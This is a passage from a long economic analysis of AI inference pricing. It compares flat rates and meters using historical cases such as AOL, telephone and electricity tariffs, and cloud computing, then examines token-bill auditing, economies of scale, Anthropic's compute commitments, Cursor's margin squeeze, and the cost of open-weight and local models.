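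AOL had resisted a flat rate because it expected people to stay online longer. It agreed to one in October 1996, under pressure from subscribers and from rivals that already offered unlimited access. The average customer's time online rose from 14 minutes a day in the summer of 1996 to 40 a year later. Ascarza, Lambrecht and Vilcassim report that use was "far greater" than AOL had forecast, and they think that people get extra pleasure from things that are free.

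Each AOL modem could serve only one caller at a time, so subscribers got busy signals and some sued. AOL stopped recruiting for a while and spent its money on more equipment. A customer who paid $19.95 a month and spent 14 minutes a day online brought in about $2.85 an hour. At 40 minutes a day AOL received $1.00 an hour, and at 64 minutes, the average in early 2000, it received 62 cents. AOL could keep the flat rate because the cost of serving each hour also fell.

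GitHub faced a similar capacity shortage when it closed sign-ups to most Copilot plans in April 2026, but it chose metered billing. The capacity AOL needed per customer grew less than threefold in the first year and was over four times the original level after more than three years. A programmer who starts working with agents can use a hundred times as many tokens within a week, and AOL could not have bought modems fast enough to keep up with growth like that.

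In the late 1990s, Berkeley researchers charged people for home internet use in the Internet Demand Experiment (INDEX). In one phase, 56 people had a free week and then paid for what they downloaded over the next six weeks, at rates between 0.1 and 20 cents a megabyte. In Odlyzko's reanalysis of the data, the average download was 193 megabytes in the free week, 143 at prices below 1 cent and 64 at prices between 1 and 2 cents. Raising the price further had much less effect. At 2 cents a megabyte, the average free week's downloads would have cost about $4.

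Odlyzko finds it hard to believe that two-thirds of what people downloaded was worth less than a couple of cents a megabyte to them, so he concludes that they dislike metering itself. But the free week came first, so some people may have used it to download things they would otherwise have downloaded in later weeks. Each point in his series also averages only about 14 weekly observations.

*Providing Internet Access* draws the opposite conclusion from the trial. It argues that flat rates waste resources and make light users pay for heavy ones, and that a provider could lower bills and raise profits by charging for the quality and amount of service. Both readings may be right. Although participants could see their spending immediately and change their plan every week, those offered a flat fee paid considerably more than the meter would have charged.

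Odlyzko argues that the internet was following the pattern of the post, the telegraph and the telephone, in which prices fell, use grew and tariffs became simpler. Britain's postal reform of 1840 replaced charges by distance with a uniform rate for letters, and long-distance telephone prices later came to depend little on distance. He explains this by the rule that simple prices suit small, frequent purchases. In a growing market, sellers also gain more from getting people used to a service than from discouraging wasteful use.

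Companies have sometimes discovered this against their will. In a later paper, Odlyzko gives the example of AT&T Wireless, which in 1998 began selling large blocks of mobile minutes with no extra charge for roaming or long distance. This led to very low prices per minute in the United States, and the industry benefited.

Still, many broadband companies sell a monthly allowance and charge for each gigabyte beyond it, as Copilot now does with credits. *Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband* (Nevo, Turner and Williams, 2016) studied customers on such a plan. A gigabyte used early in the month costs nothing at the time, but it makes going over the allowance more likely. If the extra charge is $1 and there is an even chance of going over, the gigabyte has an expected cost of about 50 cents. On the last day of the month, a customer with plenty of allowance left can use more for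 free. Subscribers used less when this expected cost was high, so they evidently kept track of it. The study concluded that pricing by use mostly removes traffic that people value little.

This is the best evidence against the view that meters destroy valuable use, though it concerns customers who had accepted an allowance. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024), an American think tank that opposes a ban on data caps, adds that a light user may be able to afford a metered plan when a flat one costs too much. In *Internet Policy's Next Frontier*, Lyons (2013) attributes the popularity of flat rates to their simplicity and predictability. An allowance keeps some of both if the customer rarely uses it up.

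Customers don't always notice when they accept a meter. *Cellular Service Demand*, a study of mobile phone bills, found that customers lose track of their remaining free minutes and make predictable mistakes in choosing plans.

### Cloud computing

In the 1960s most companies could not afford a computer. Time-sharing firms let many customers use one machine over telephone lines and typically charged for connection time, processor time and storage. Customers accepted these charges because the alternative was to buy a computer. When small computers became cheap over the next two decades, many customers with steady workloads bought their own.

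Amazon revived the idea in 2006, when it began renting a small virtual computer for 10 cents an hour with no contract. In 2009 it added reserved machines, which cost $325 for a year plus 3 cents for each hour of use. Like Hopkinson's tariff, this combined a fixed charge for capacity with a lower price for use. Reserving a machine saved the customer money if it ran for more than 4,643 hours, or about 53 per cent of the year. Amazon could also plan better, because it knew someone would pay for those machines.

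Later that year Amazon began selling spare capacity at spot prices, which move with supply and demand. The customer gets a large discount, but Amazon can take the machine back at short notice. This suits a job that can stop and start again, such as rendering a film, but not a system that must stay available, such as a hospital's records.

Companies accepted metered cloud computing more easily than households accepted metered telephone calls. They were used to buying enough computers for the busiest day of the year and leaving them half idle, so paying by the hour often lowered the bill and always let them pay later. Start-ups could begin without buying computers. Engineers decided how many machines to run, and the number of hours was easy to check.

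Companies don't like every meter, however. Odlyzko argues that businesses go to great trouble over a price when a few experts can deal with it, but prefer simplicity when it would take many small decisions by many employees. McDonald's, he observes, gives its customers free sugar but employs specialists to buy its own supply as cheaply as possible. Cloud computing is mostly a matter for experts, but even there customers often prefer flat rates, according to *Flat-Rate Bias*, which describes a "taxi meter effect" in which watching the fare go up makes a ride less enjoyable.

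Some AI customers can manage metered use more easily than others. A software company that builds a model into its product has engineers who can compare prices, cache text and test a cheaper model. A law firm with 2,000 staff can't ask each of them to consider the token price of an email. Cloud computing is therefore a much better precedent for metered sales to the software company than for making the law firm's staff watch a meter.

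### How AI compares

| Service | Where most of the cost lies | Who controls the amount | Ceiling on use | Can the customer check the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Capacity, plus fuel | The household | Its appliances | Yes, from the meter |
| Local telephone calls | Capacity | The caller | Hours in the day | Yes, if itemised |
| Home internet | Capacity | The user, and software running unasked | Speed of the line | Roughly |
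| Rented cloud machines | Capacity | The customer's engineers | The customer's budget | Yes, from hours and prices |
| Chatting with a model | Capacity | The user asks, the model sets the length | Reading speed | Not the token count |
| AI agents | Capacity | The agent and its settings, once started | The customer's budget | Not the token count |

All six services need expensive equipment, so equipment costs alone don't separate the ones that kept flat rates from the ones that didn't. Whether the equipment is being used to capacity matters more. A local call at midnight cost the telephone company almost nothing, like an answer from one of the idle servers described earlier.

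Agents differ most from the earlier services in how much control customers have over the bill. A household that gets a large electricity bill can turn down the heating. Someone who starts an agent can't predict how many steps it will take, so they are charged for usage they didn't choose. A spending limit restores some control, but the job stops half done if the limit is reached. In Herweg's terms, agents make demand uncertain, which favours a flat rate, but also expensive to meet, which favours a meter.

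The case for a meter is stronger for agents because their usage has no natural limit. Phone companies could safely sell unlimited local calls because callers had limited time to talk, and even AOL's customers took more than three years to reach an hour of use a day. Chat is similarly limited by how fast people read. These histories therefore suggest a flat rate for chat and some kind of meter for agents, with an allowance so that small users don't have to think about the meter.

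### Checking a token bill

Customers who pay by the token have to trust the seller's count, because the provider both runs the model and counts the tokens. By contrast, a government inspector can test an electricity meter, and customers can check a telephone bill against the calls they remember making.

The same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with the word "Damascus". The model may have produced two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same answer.

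The provider's profit is what it charges for the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the actual tokens and any cost of hiding the difference. If it sells a million answers of 500 tokens each at $40 per million tokens, it charges $20,000. Overstating the count by 5 per cent would bring in another $1,000 for the same output.

Requiring providers to publish the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token would help a little, because a customer could then challenge a split of the text that the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a provider can't expect to find the longest plausible split in a reasonable time. However, their quick method finds plausible splits that are longer than the true one, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running it.

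Their remedy is to charge by the character, which customers can count for themselves. They prove that, among prices that add up token by token, only a uniform price per character leaves no reward for misreporting. If a provider charges $40 per million tokens and its tokens average four characters, it could charge $10 per million characters and earn the same on average. It would earn more than before on long tokens and less on short ones, even though both take about the same computing time to produce.

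An auditor is another possibility. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe one who sends the provider a series of questions. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need to produce exactly that text, and subtracts the estimate from the number reported. Call the difference *E*. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

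new score = old score × (1 + λ × *E*)

Here λ, which is unrelated to Herweg's λ, sets how much each answer can change the auditor's score. The auditor accuses the provider when the score passes 20. If the provider is honest, the differences average zero and the expected score stays at 1, so the score has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If λ is 0.05 and the provider adds one token to every answer, the score rises by 5 per cent each time and passes 20 after 62 answers. Real differences vary from answer to answer, but in experiments with open-weight models the test detected simulated cheating after fewer than about 70 answers.

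The auditor needs the model's probabilities, which are easy to get for an open-weight model but require the provider's cooperation, or a law, for a closed one. The test also covers only how a provider splits visible text into tokens. Customers can't see many of the reasoning tokens they pay for, so a provider could invent some without changing the answer. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite separate work on detecting invented tokens and on catching providers that run a cheaper model than the one they charge for.

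These papers show that providers have a reason and the means to cheat, but not that any company does. A large provider would risk far more than it could gain from a few extra tokens per answer. Even an honest provider, though, can't easily prove that its token count is right. Providers also control how long the model reasons by default, which affects the bill much more than splitting a word such as "Damascus" into four tokens.

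### Caps and budgets in 2026

Companies have mostly responded to metered AI by restricting its use, with the user budgets, monthly limits and cheaper default models described earlier. Overspending like Uber's is easy because the employee who starts an agent doesn't pay for it, and the person who pays may not find out until the invoice arrives. TechRadar put the line "The invoice you didn't see coming" at the head of an opinion article by Letts (2026), *The way we use and pay for AI is changing*.

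A cap makes metered pricing something like a flat rate for staff. They don't have to think about prices until their allowance runs out, and the finance department knows the largest possible bill. Odlyzko saw the same division of labour at McDonald's.

But individual caps can restrict the heaviest users even when the company has budget to spare. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 95 would use $8 of AI a month and five would use $150, for a total of $1,510. With a cap of $50 each, the company has authorised up to $5,000 but spends only $1,010, and the five heavy users lose two-thirds of what they wanted. A shared budget of $2,000 would have covered everybody, with a lower maximum bill. GitHub pools credits this way up to the allowance, though one runaway agent could use up the credits others needed.

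Individuals have complained loudly about metering, as Copilot's subscribers did in June, and they can often switch to a rival's flat plan. AOL dropped its hourly charges under that kind of pressure, and Anthropic dropped its plan to sell Fable 5 only by the token. Businesses have been less able, or less inclined, to avoid metering. GitHub's credit use and the spending per employee that Ramp tracks both rose in the months after Copilot's change. Customers who complain about metering may keep using a metered service when the work is worth the price.

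## The case that serving at scale favours a few large companies

Some people expect a few large companies to supply nearly all the machines that run AI models. They argue that a large provider keeps its machines busier, pays less for each hour of machine time and spreads the cost of training over more answers. It can also sell its own applications, which compete with those of the companies that buy its models.

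### Customers who are busy at different times

The cost-per-token formula gives a cost of $1.48 per million tokens for the example $20-an-hour server when it is 25 per cent full, and $0.74 when it is 50 per cent full. If the market price is $1, a provider with half-full machines earns 26 cents on every million tokens, and one with quarter-full machines loses 48 cents. To match its rival's cost, the second provider would have to double its sales on the same machines or rent them at half the price.

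A large provider can keep its machines busy by combining customers who work at different hours. Suppose a company in San Francisco needs ten servers during its eight-hour working day and one server for the other sixteen hours. It has to pay for ten servers all day but uses only 40 per cent of their capacity. Similar companies in London and Singapore work at different times, so that the three working days follow one another without overlapping. A provider serving all three needs twelve servers at any time, ten for the company at work and one for each of the others. Those twelve are always in use, whereas the companies would need thirty if each had its own.

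Real customers overlap more than that. Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, models the gain from pooling *n* customers of equal size whose demand has a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one customer's busy moments have no connection with another's, and if it is 1, they are all busy at once. Pooling shrinks both the idle capacity and the reserve that a provider holds for sudden bursts to this fraction of what a single customer would need:

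√( (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) / *n* )

Kingsley assumes that a customer alone leaves 15 per cent of its capacity idle and keeps 12 per cent in reserve. After further losses, such as maintenance and answers that arrive too late, 59.6 per cent of the capacity produces billable tokens. For eight customers with a correlation of 0.3, the fraction is 0.62, so idle capacity falls to 9.3 per cent and the reserve to 7.5 per cent, and billable output rises to 66.9 per cent. Buildings and equipment account for 87 per cent of the cost and electricity for less than 4 per cent, so the cost per million tokens falls almost in inverse proportion to billable output, from $1.56 to about $1.39. Kingsley assumed most of the inputs, including the price of the machines, so the pattern is more reliable than the dollar figures.

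The waste may be larger in practice. According to *Cloud Native System for LLM Inference Serving* (2025), more than 70 per cent of the resources that providers set aside for a model sit idle outside peak periods.

Companies that train models can use idle servers for research, an option that companies that only serve models lack. DeepSeek moved servers to research at night, and Anthropic could do the same on a larger scale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, according to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

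AI providers can't pool demand across all their customers as electricity companies could. A chip loaded with one model can't answer requests for another until it loads that model's parameters, so each model has its own pool of customers. A provider with thirty little-used models may therefore use less of its machines' capacity than a smaller provider with a single popular model.

### Samuel Insull and the load factor

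In 1892 Samuel Insull took over Chicago Edison, then one of many small electricity companies in the city. Most of its customers used electricity for lighting, on the same winter evenings, so its generators produced little for the rest of the day. Insull managed the business by its load factor, the average output divided by the peak.

Suppose a power station can supply 10 megawatts, and its lighting customers use all of that for four hours a day and nothing otherwise. Its load factor is 17 per cent. If factories then take 8 megawatts for ten daytime hours, the load factor rises to 50 per cent. The station doesn't need another generator, and its cost per unit sold falls by two-thirds.

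Insull adopted Arthur Wright's demand tariff and offered low prices to customers who would use power outside the evening peak, such as street railways, which ran all day, and ice makers, which were busiest in summer. The extra sales paid for larger steam turbines, which made electricity more cheaply than small ones. He also bought up his rivals, and by 1907 his company, renamed Commonwealth Edison, supplied most of Chicago.

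Insull had already proposed regulation in 1898, when he told the industry's trade association that states should set electricity prices and in return protect each company from competition in its territory. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin created commissions to regulate electricity companies, and most other states followed. Insull later borrowed heavily to buy utilities across the country through holding companies, which own shares in other companies. His group collapsed in 1932, and three years later Congress passed a law to break up the large holding companies and regulate what remained.

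AI companies share Insull's reason for wanting varied customers, but part of his case for monopoly doesn't apply to them. Two electricity companies competing to serve the same street had to put up two sets of wires. AI providers reach their customers over existing internet connections, and a software developer can often switch models by editing a few lines of code.

### Cheaper machines and more answers per model

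Large providers can also get computing at a lower price. Anthropic said in its November share filing that computing under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It blamed the short-term purchases for most of its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A company that builds a data centre has to recover the cost over years, so it will accept a lower price from a customer who commits to paying for years. Small providers can rarely make a commitment that a lender would trust. But even Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies in the world, had to buy expensive short-term capacity because its sales outgrew the capacity under its long-term contracts.

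Some of the largest companies design their own chips. Suppose a design costs $500 million and saves $5,000 on each chip compared with buying from Nvidia. A company would break even at 100,000 chips and come out $4.5 billion ahead at a million, while a company that needed only 10,000 would lose $450 million. Google runs its models on its own chips, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity.

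Amazon also agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). That stake gives Amazon a reason to favour Anthropic when chips are short. Still, Anthropic benefits from Trainium without designing a chip, and smaller companies that rent Trainium machines from Amazon can benefit too, if Amazon passes on enough of the saving.

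Large companies also spread the cost of engineers over more usage. *Democratizing LLM Efficiency* (2025) notes that the biggest providers employ specialists to find small gains in speed. A 1 per cent cut in running costs would save Anthropic about $48 million a year at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026. The same cut would save a provider that spends $10 million a year $100,000, less than the salary of the engineer who found it.

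Research makes by far the largest difference. Anthropic's $9.7 billion of research computing came to about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in the same half-year. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend about $6 per dollar of revenue to match that amount.

### Anthropic's commitments

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, Nolan reports. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. Sean's newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) puts the minimum owed to the three largest cloud companies at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. The $895.4 billion total excludes a further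 $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic can leave some of the contracts early. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the October version of the filing listed seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70 per cent by value were non-cancellable. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

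Contracts like these make it harder for others to enter the market. Newcomers can't buy capacity that Anthropic has reserved, and a supplier with a limited number of chips will prefer a customer who signs for ten years. The contracts also change how Anthropic would respond to a price war. Because it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, it gains from selling at any price above the short-run marginal cost, which was about 2 cents per million tokens in the earlier example. A newcomer still deciding whether to buy machines would need at least 37 cents.

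This is risky for Anthropic because its customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that most can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of service they had not yet received. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. If token prices had halved and customers had bought no more, revenue would have been $5.8 billion, leaving $0.2 billion after computing for salaries and other costs. Anthropic has been trying to reduce the mismatch by offering companies lower token prices in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Those contracts would also make it harder for rivals to win its customers.

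Insull's group failed because its assets lost value after 1929 while its debts stayed the same. If an AI company failed the same way, whoever took over its machines could sell computing time on them cheaply. Large commitments can therefore keep newcomers out for years, then make it cheaper for them to enter if demand falls short.

### Application makers that buy from a rival

Many companies build a product on someone else's model and pay for it by the token. They are in a difficult position when the supplier starts selling a similar product.

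An application maker that competes with its own model supplier can face what competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. Suppose it charges $20 a month and its average customer uses tokens with a list price of $24.60. It loses $4.60 on each customer, a gross margin of minus 23 per cent. If the supplier's own cost is half the list price, the supplier can sell the same plan for $20 and keep $7.70. The application maker can't raise its price without losing customers to the supplier, which makes money whether they stay or switch.

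Cursor, a programming tool, came close to this example. Its maker, Anysphere, grew quickly by reselling access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic launched its own programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and by late that year it had overtaken Cursor in revenue, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. The commentator ethanding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, cites unnamed sources who put Cursor's margin at minus 23 per cent, after at least a year of being slightly positive. He blames Anthropic for selling Claude Code subscriptions at well below its price per token.

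Cursor responded by training its own model, Composer. According to TechCrunch reporting relayed by the newsletter Memorandum, this brought only a slight gross profit, and Cursor still lost money on individual developers. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion, and the purchase closed in August, according to the trade publication Forkast. The research firm IDC (2026) had argued in June that training a stronger model of its own on SpaceX's computers would give Cursor more control over its margins and make it less dependent on competitors.

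A supplier can also hurt an application maker without changing its prices, by restricting access to its models. IDC (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had decided to end Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November 2026. Programmers could still use some OpenAI models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, but Cursor lost its contractual right to future models.

Spellbook, a Canadian company, is less exposed to the price of tokens. It sells lawyers an assistant that drafts and checks contracts inside Microsoft Word, using models from OpenAI and other companies. A 50-page contract is about 33,000 tokens. Reading it and writing 3,000 tokens of comments costs about 38 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, so a lawyer who checks a hundred contracts a month uses less than $40 of tokens. Law firms pay enough for specialist software to cover that. But Microsoft sells its own assistant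 inside Word, and the model companies sell general assistants that can also read contracts, so Spellbook has to offer lawyers something those products don't, such as checks against a firm's own past contracts.

Cursor's sale price shows that an application maker can be very valuable even under pressure from its suppliers. But Cursor now belongs to a company with its own models and data centres, which is the outcome to expect if serving at scale favours a few large companies.

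### Korinek and Vipra on market structure

Korinek and Vipra (2024) give the fullest economic treatment of the argument in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They divide a model's costs into a large fixed cost for training, a smaller one for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost per answer. One model can also serve programmers, doctors and travel agents, so a company can spread the training cost over many markets.

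The number of companies that can survive then depends on whether the cost of keeping up grows faster than the market. Suppose AI companies together keep $30 billion a year after paying to serve customers, and each must spend $10 billion a year to stay near the front. The market then supports three companies. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had been roughly tripling every year. If the $10 billion becomes $31 billion while the market's $30 billion only doubles, there is room for one company and nearly a second. If the $30 billion quadruples, there is room for three and nearly a fourth. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the cost or the market will grow faster. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, far faster than the estimated growth in computing spending, but some of that revenue growth came at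 the expense of other sellers.

Korinek and Vipra also compare AI with the search engines and social networks that came to dominate their markets in the 2000s. Those companies benefited from network effects, because each new user made the service more useful to others. A ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. User input can help improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra don't regard it as the main source of quality. They worry more that a lab with better models will use them to build the next ones faster and pull further ahead.

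Customer inertia also matters, and it depends partly on pricing. Korinek and Vipra point out that flat subscriptions discourage people from signing up with several providers, since each subscription costs the same however little they use it. A customer who pays by the token can send one request to OpenAI and the next to Google at no extra cost. Metered pricing therefore weakens the case for concentration, at least among customers with the staff to compare suppliers.

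Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, when one company controls successive stages of production, such as chips, models and applications. Such a company can refuse to supply rivals or charge them more. It can also lower prices, because a customer pays one profit margin instead of two. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing rules from public utilities, including a requirement to treat similar customers alike, which could have protected Cursor. Insull accepted rules of that kind in exchange for a monopoly, whereas Korinek and Vipra propose them to prevent one.

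Part of the argument weakened while they were writing. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market that OpenAI led by a wide margin. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They concluded that a well-funded newcomer could still enter the market.

### How small an efficient provider can be

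The minimum efficient scale is the size at which a company's average cost stops falling much. If a company can reach it with a small share of the market, many companies can serve models at about the same cost, and the largest have an advantage only in training and purchasing.

Erdil's efficient set-up for a 70-billion-parameter model, described earlier, needed only seven chips, but large mixture-of-experts models need more. DeepSeek-R1 divides much of each layer into 256 groups of parameters and uses only eight of them for each token, so two users' tokens seldom need the same group. On a single eight-chip server, the chips spend their time fetching groups that only a few users share. If a provider spreads the groups over about a hundred chips, each chip holds only a few groups and processes all the tokens that need them, from thousands of users. According to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference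 Theoretical Model* (2025), this is why a provider needs several servers to run such models efficiently.

Yuan and Long calculate how much this saves. The last row below applies their hourly cost to a cluster with a tenth of the customers.

| DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia H100 chips | Cost per hour | Output tokens per hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips, 16 users | $21 | 0.98 million | $21 |
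| 96 chips, full | $252 | 963 million | $0.26 |
| 96 chips, one-tenth full | $252 | 96 million | $2.62 |

Yuan and Long put the cost on clusters of 96 to 320 chips at 20 to 30 cents, so going from 96 chips to 320 saves little. These clusters cost $4 million to $13 million. Yuan and Long are arguing for a chip aimed at buyers who can't fill a cluster, so they have a reason to stress how hard it is to fill one.

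The speed in their 96-chip calculation comes from an experiment in which LMSYS, a group that works on open-source software for running models, served DeepSeek on twelve rented eight-chip servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a cost of 20 cents per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek then charged. Each server ran nearly as fast as DeepSeek's own, and LMSYS used about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek did on an average day. This is the best evidence that a company doesn't have to be very large to serve models efficiently, although the test was a benchmark with a steady supply of requests.

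Finding enough customers to fill a cluster is harder than buying the machines. A full 96-chip cluster would generate about 23 billion tokens a day. Someone who reads answers for 20 minutes a day gets through about 12,000 tokens, so filling the cluster would take 1.9 million such people, or about 77,000 programmers whose agents write as much as Willison's did on the day Fable 5 came out. A provider doesn't have to fill the cluster to save money, since at one-tenth full it still costs an eighth as much per token as a single server. But the provider couldn't match the price of a competitor whose cluster was full.

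New hardware raises the number of customers a provider needs to run efficiently. On Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) measured 7,583 output tokens a second per chip, 2.7 times the speed of the H100. If all 72 chips generated text at that rate, one system would produce 47 billion tokens a day, more than a quarter of what DeepSeek's entire service generated in a day in February 2025. The number of efficient providers can grow only if demand rises faster than the output of each new machine.

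Pooling more than a few customers also adds little. In Kingsley's model, going from eight customers to an unlimited number would raise billable output from 66.9 to 68.3 per cent of capacity and cut the cost per million tokens by only 3 cents. The limit depends on how closely customers' demand is correlated, so pooling eight customers in different industries and time zones can bring a larger gain than pooling a hundred banks in New York. Kingsley argues that small operators could get most of the benefit by sharing a data centre and pooling their demand over its network.

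The clusters and the pooling model reveal little about chip prices, and long contracts still give large buyers a price advantage of unknown size. Both also leave out the cost of research. Half a year of Anthropic's spending on research computing would buy at least 700 clusters of the kind Yuan and Long describe. Many companies could afford one cluster, but unless they train or license a model, they can serve only models with published parameters.

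## The case that per-use prices push users to open and local models

Only Anthropic and its licensees can sell Claude, but anybody with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model, usually without paying its developer for each answer. People who expect the market to spread across many suppliers argue that charging for every use makes customers look for a cheaper option, and that open-weight models let them switch to a cheaper host or run the model on their own machines.

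### Many hosts for one model

Suppose a company publishes a model's parameters and sells access to the model at $1 per million tokens. An efficient host can serve it for 26 cents, the cost that Yuan and Long calculated for a full 96-chip cluster. That host can charge 80 cents and still earn 54, and another can undercut it by charging 60. Every host has the same parameters and customers can switch in a few minutes, so hosts should keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the cost of serving. The owner of a closed model competes with other models but not with other sellers of its own.

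Some evidence supports this case. In 2025 it cost LMSYS about a fifth of DeepSeek's own price to serve DeepSeek's model, which left plenty of room to undercut DeepSeek. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of the tokens on a gateway run by the web company Vercel in August 2026.

Customers may be less ready to switch hosts than the argument assumes, though. A seller facing a price elasticity of ε earns the most by charging

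price = cost × ε / (ε − 1)

If the elasticity ε is 20, a host's most profitable price is about 5 per cent above cost. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11 between hosts of the same model, which would make that price ten times the cost. Even at the top of their confidence interval, 1.5, it would be three times the cost. Their estimate reflects how customers respond to price changes within days, and more customers would presumably switch hosts over several months. But hosts differ in speed and reliability, and a host can cut its costs by quantising the model, at a loss of accuracy that customers may not notice.

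Competition between hosts also doesn't spread serving across many data centres. As prices fall, hosts with half-empty servers find it harder to survive, for the reasons given in the previous section. Open-weight models could therefore weaken closed-model developers while leaving most of the serving to a few big data centres.

### A machine the user already owns

Running a model on a laptop bought for other work adds only the cost of electricity, because the owner has already paid for the machine, as with the idle server described earlier. If the laptop draws 100 watts while writing 80 tokens a second, a million tokens take about three and a half hours and use 0.35 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 5 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. GPT-6 Luna costs 50 cents per million output tokens.

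A $4,000 machine bought to run models costs $111 a month if it lasts three years. At a hosted price of $1 per million tokens, $111 buys 111 million tokens. To produce that many in a 30-day month, the machine would have to generate 43 tokens a second without pause. At a hosted price of $0.30, it would have to generate 143 a second.

This sum leaves a lot out. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest, with a hosted price of $1.

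| Assumption | Tokens per second needed |
|---|---|
| $4,000 machine, running nonstop for three years | 43 |
| It draws 575 watts, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | 67 |
| Its owner sells it for $1,000 at the end | 32 |
| Its owner spends two hours a month on upkeep, at $60 an hour | 89 |
| The hosted price halves every 1.1 years, as Du found for cheap models | 95 |
| It runs only in office hours (176 hours a month) | 175 |

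Hosts charge less for input tokens, which complicates the comparison. Suppose nine-tenths of the tokens are input at 10 cents per million and the rest are output at $1 per million. The average price is then 19 cents per million, and to break even the machine has to read 203 tokens a second and write 23. If it reads five times as fast as it writes, as DeepSeek's servers did, this load is equivalent to writing 63 tokens a second.

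With batching, an office of ten people, or one person running ten agents, can get several times as many tokens from the same hardware as one person asking one question at a time.

Edge0 (2026), a company that develops models for personal computers, reports that its 145-billion-parameter model generates more than 80 tokens a second on a compatible laptop. At that speed, a $4,000 laptop would have to run for about 13 hours a day to match a hosted price of $1 per million tokens, and it could not match a price of $0.30 even if it ran all day. Edge0 also reports peak memory use of 29 gigabytes. That is only 1.6 bits per parameter, so the software must either compress the model severely or leave much of it on disk.

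A person chatting with a model won't come near these volumes. The full-time reader described earlier gets through 6.3 million tokens a month, which would cost $6.30 at $1 per million. To justify the purchase, a buyer needs agents that write day and night or a reason other than cost. A hospital or law firm, for example, may not be allowed to send its records to an outside company, whatever the hosted price.

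### A payback period that moves with the price

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of the cost of hardware and electricity with what providers of closed models would charge for the same number of tokens. In one case, a $2,000 gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, runs a 32-billion-parameter model at 200 tokens a second through the working day and produces about 127 million tokens a month. Those tokens would cost about $900 at GPT-5's prices, so the card pays for itself in 2.3 months. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, needs $240,000 of chips, which take 69 months to pay for themselves compared with using GPT-5.

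The short payback periods depend on 2025 prices. At GPT-6 Luna's price, the same 127 million tokens cost $46. Generating them locally uses $15 of electricity, so the card takes 64 months to pay for itself. Luna is also probably better than the local model.

Payback also depends on heavy use. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and estimate payback in three months or less. But 10 million tokens would have cost only $71 at GPT-5's prices, so payback at that level of use would take about 29 months. The calculation also assumes that two-thirds of all tokens are output, whereas most of the tokens agents use are input. It leaves out the costs of staff and maintenance, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work.

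### What laptops and phones could run in 2026

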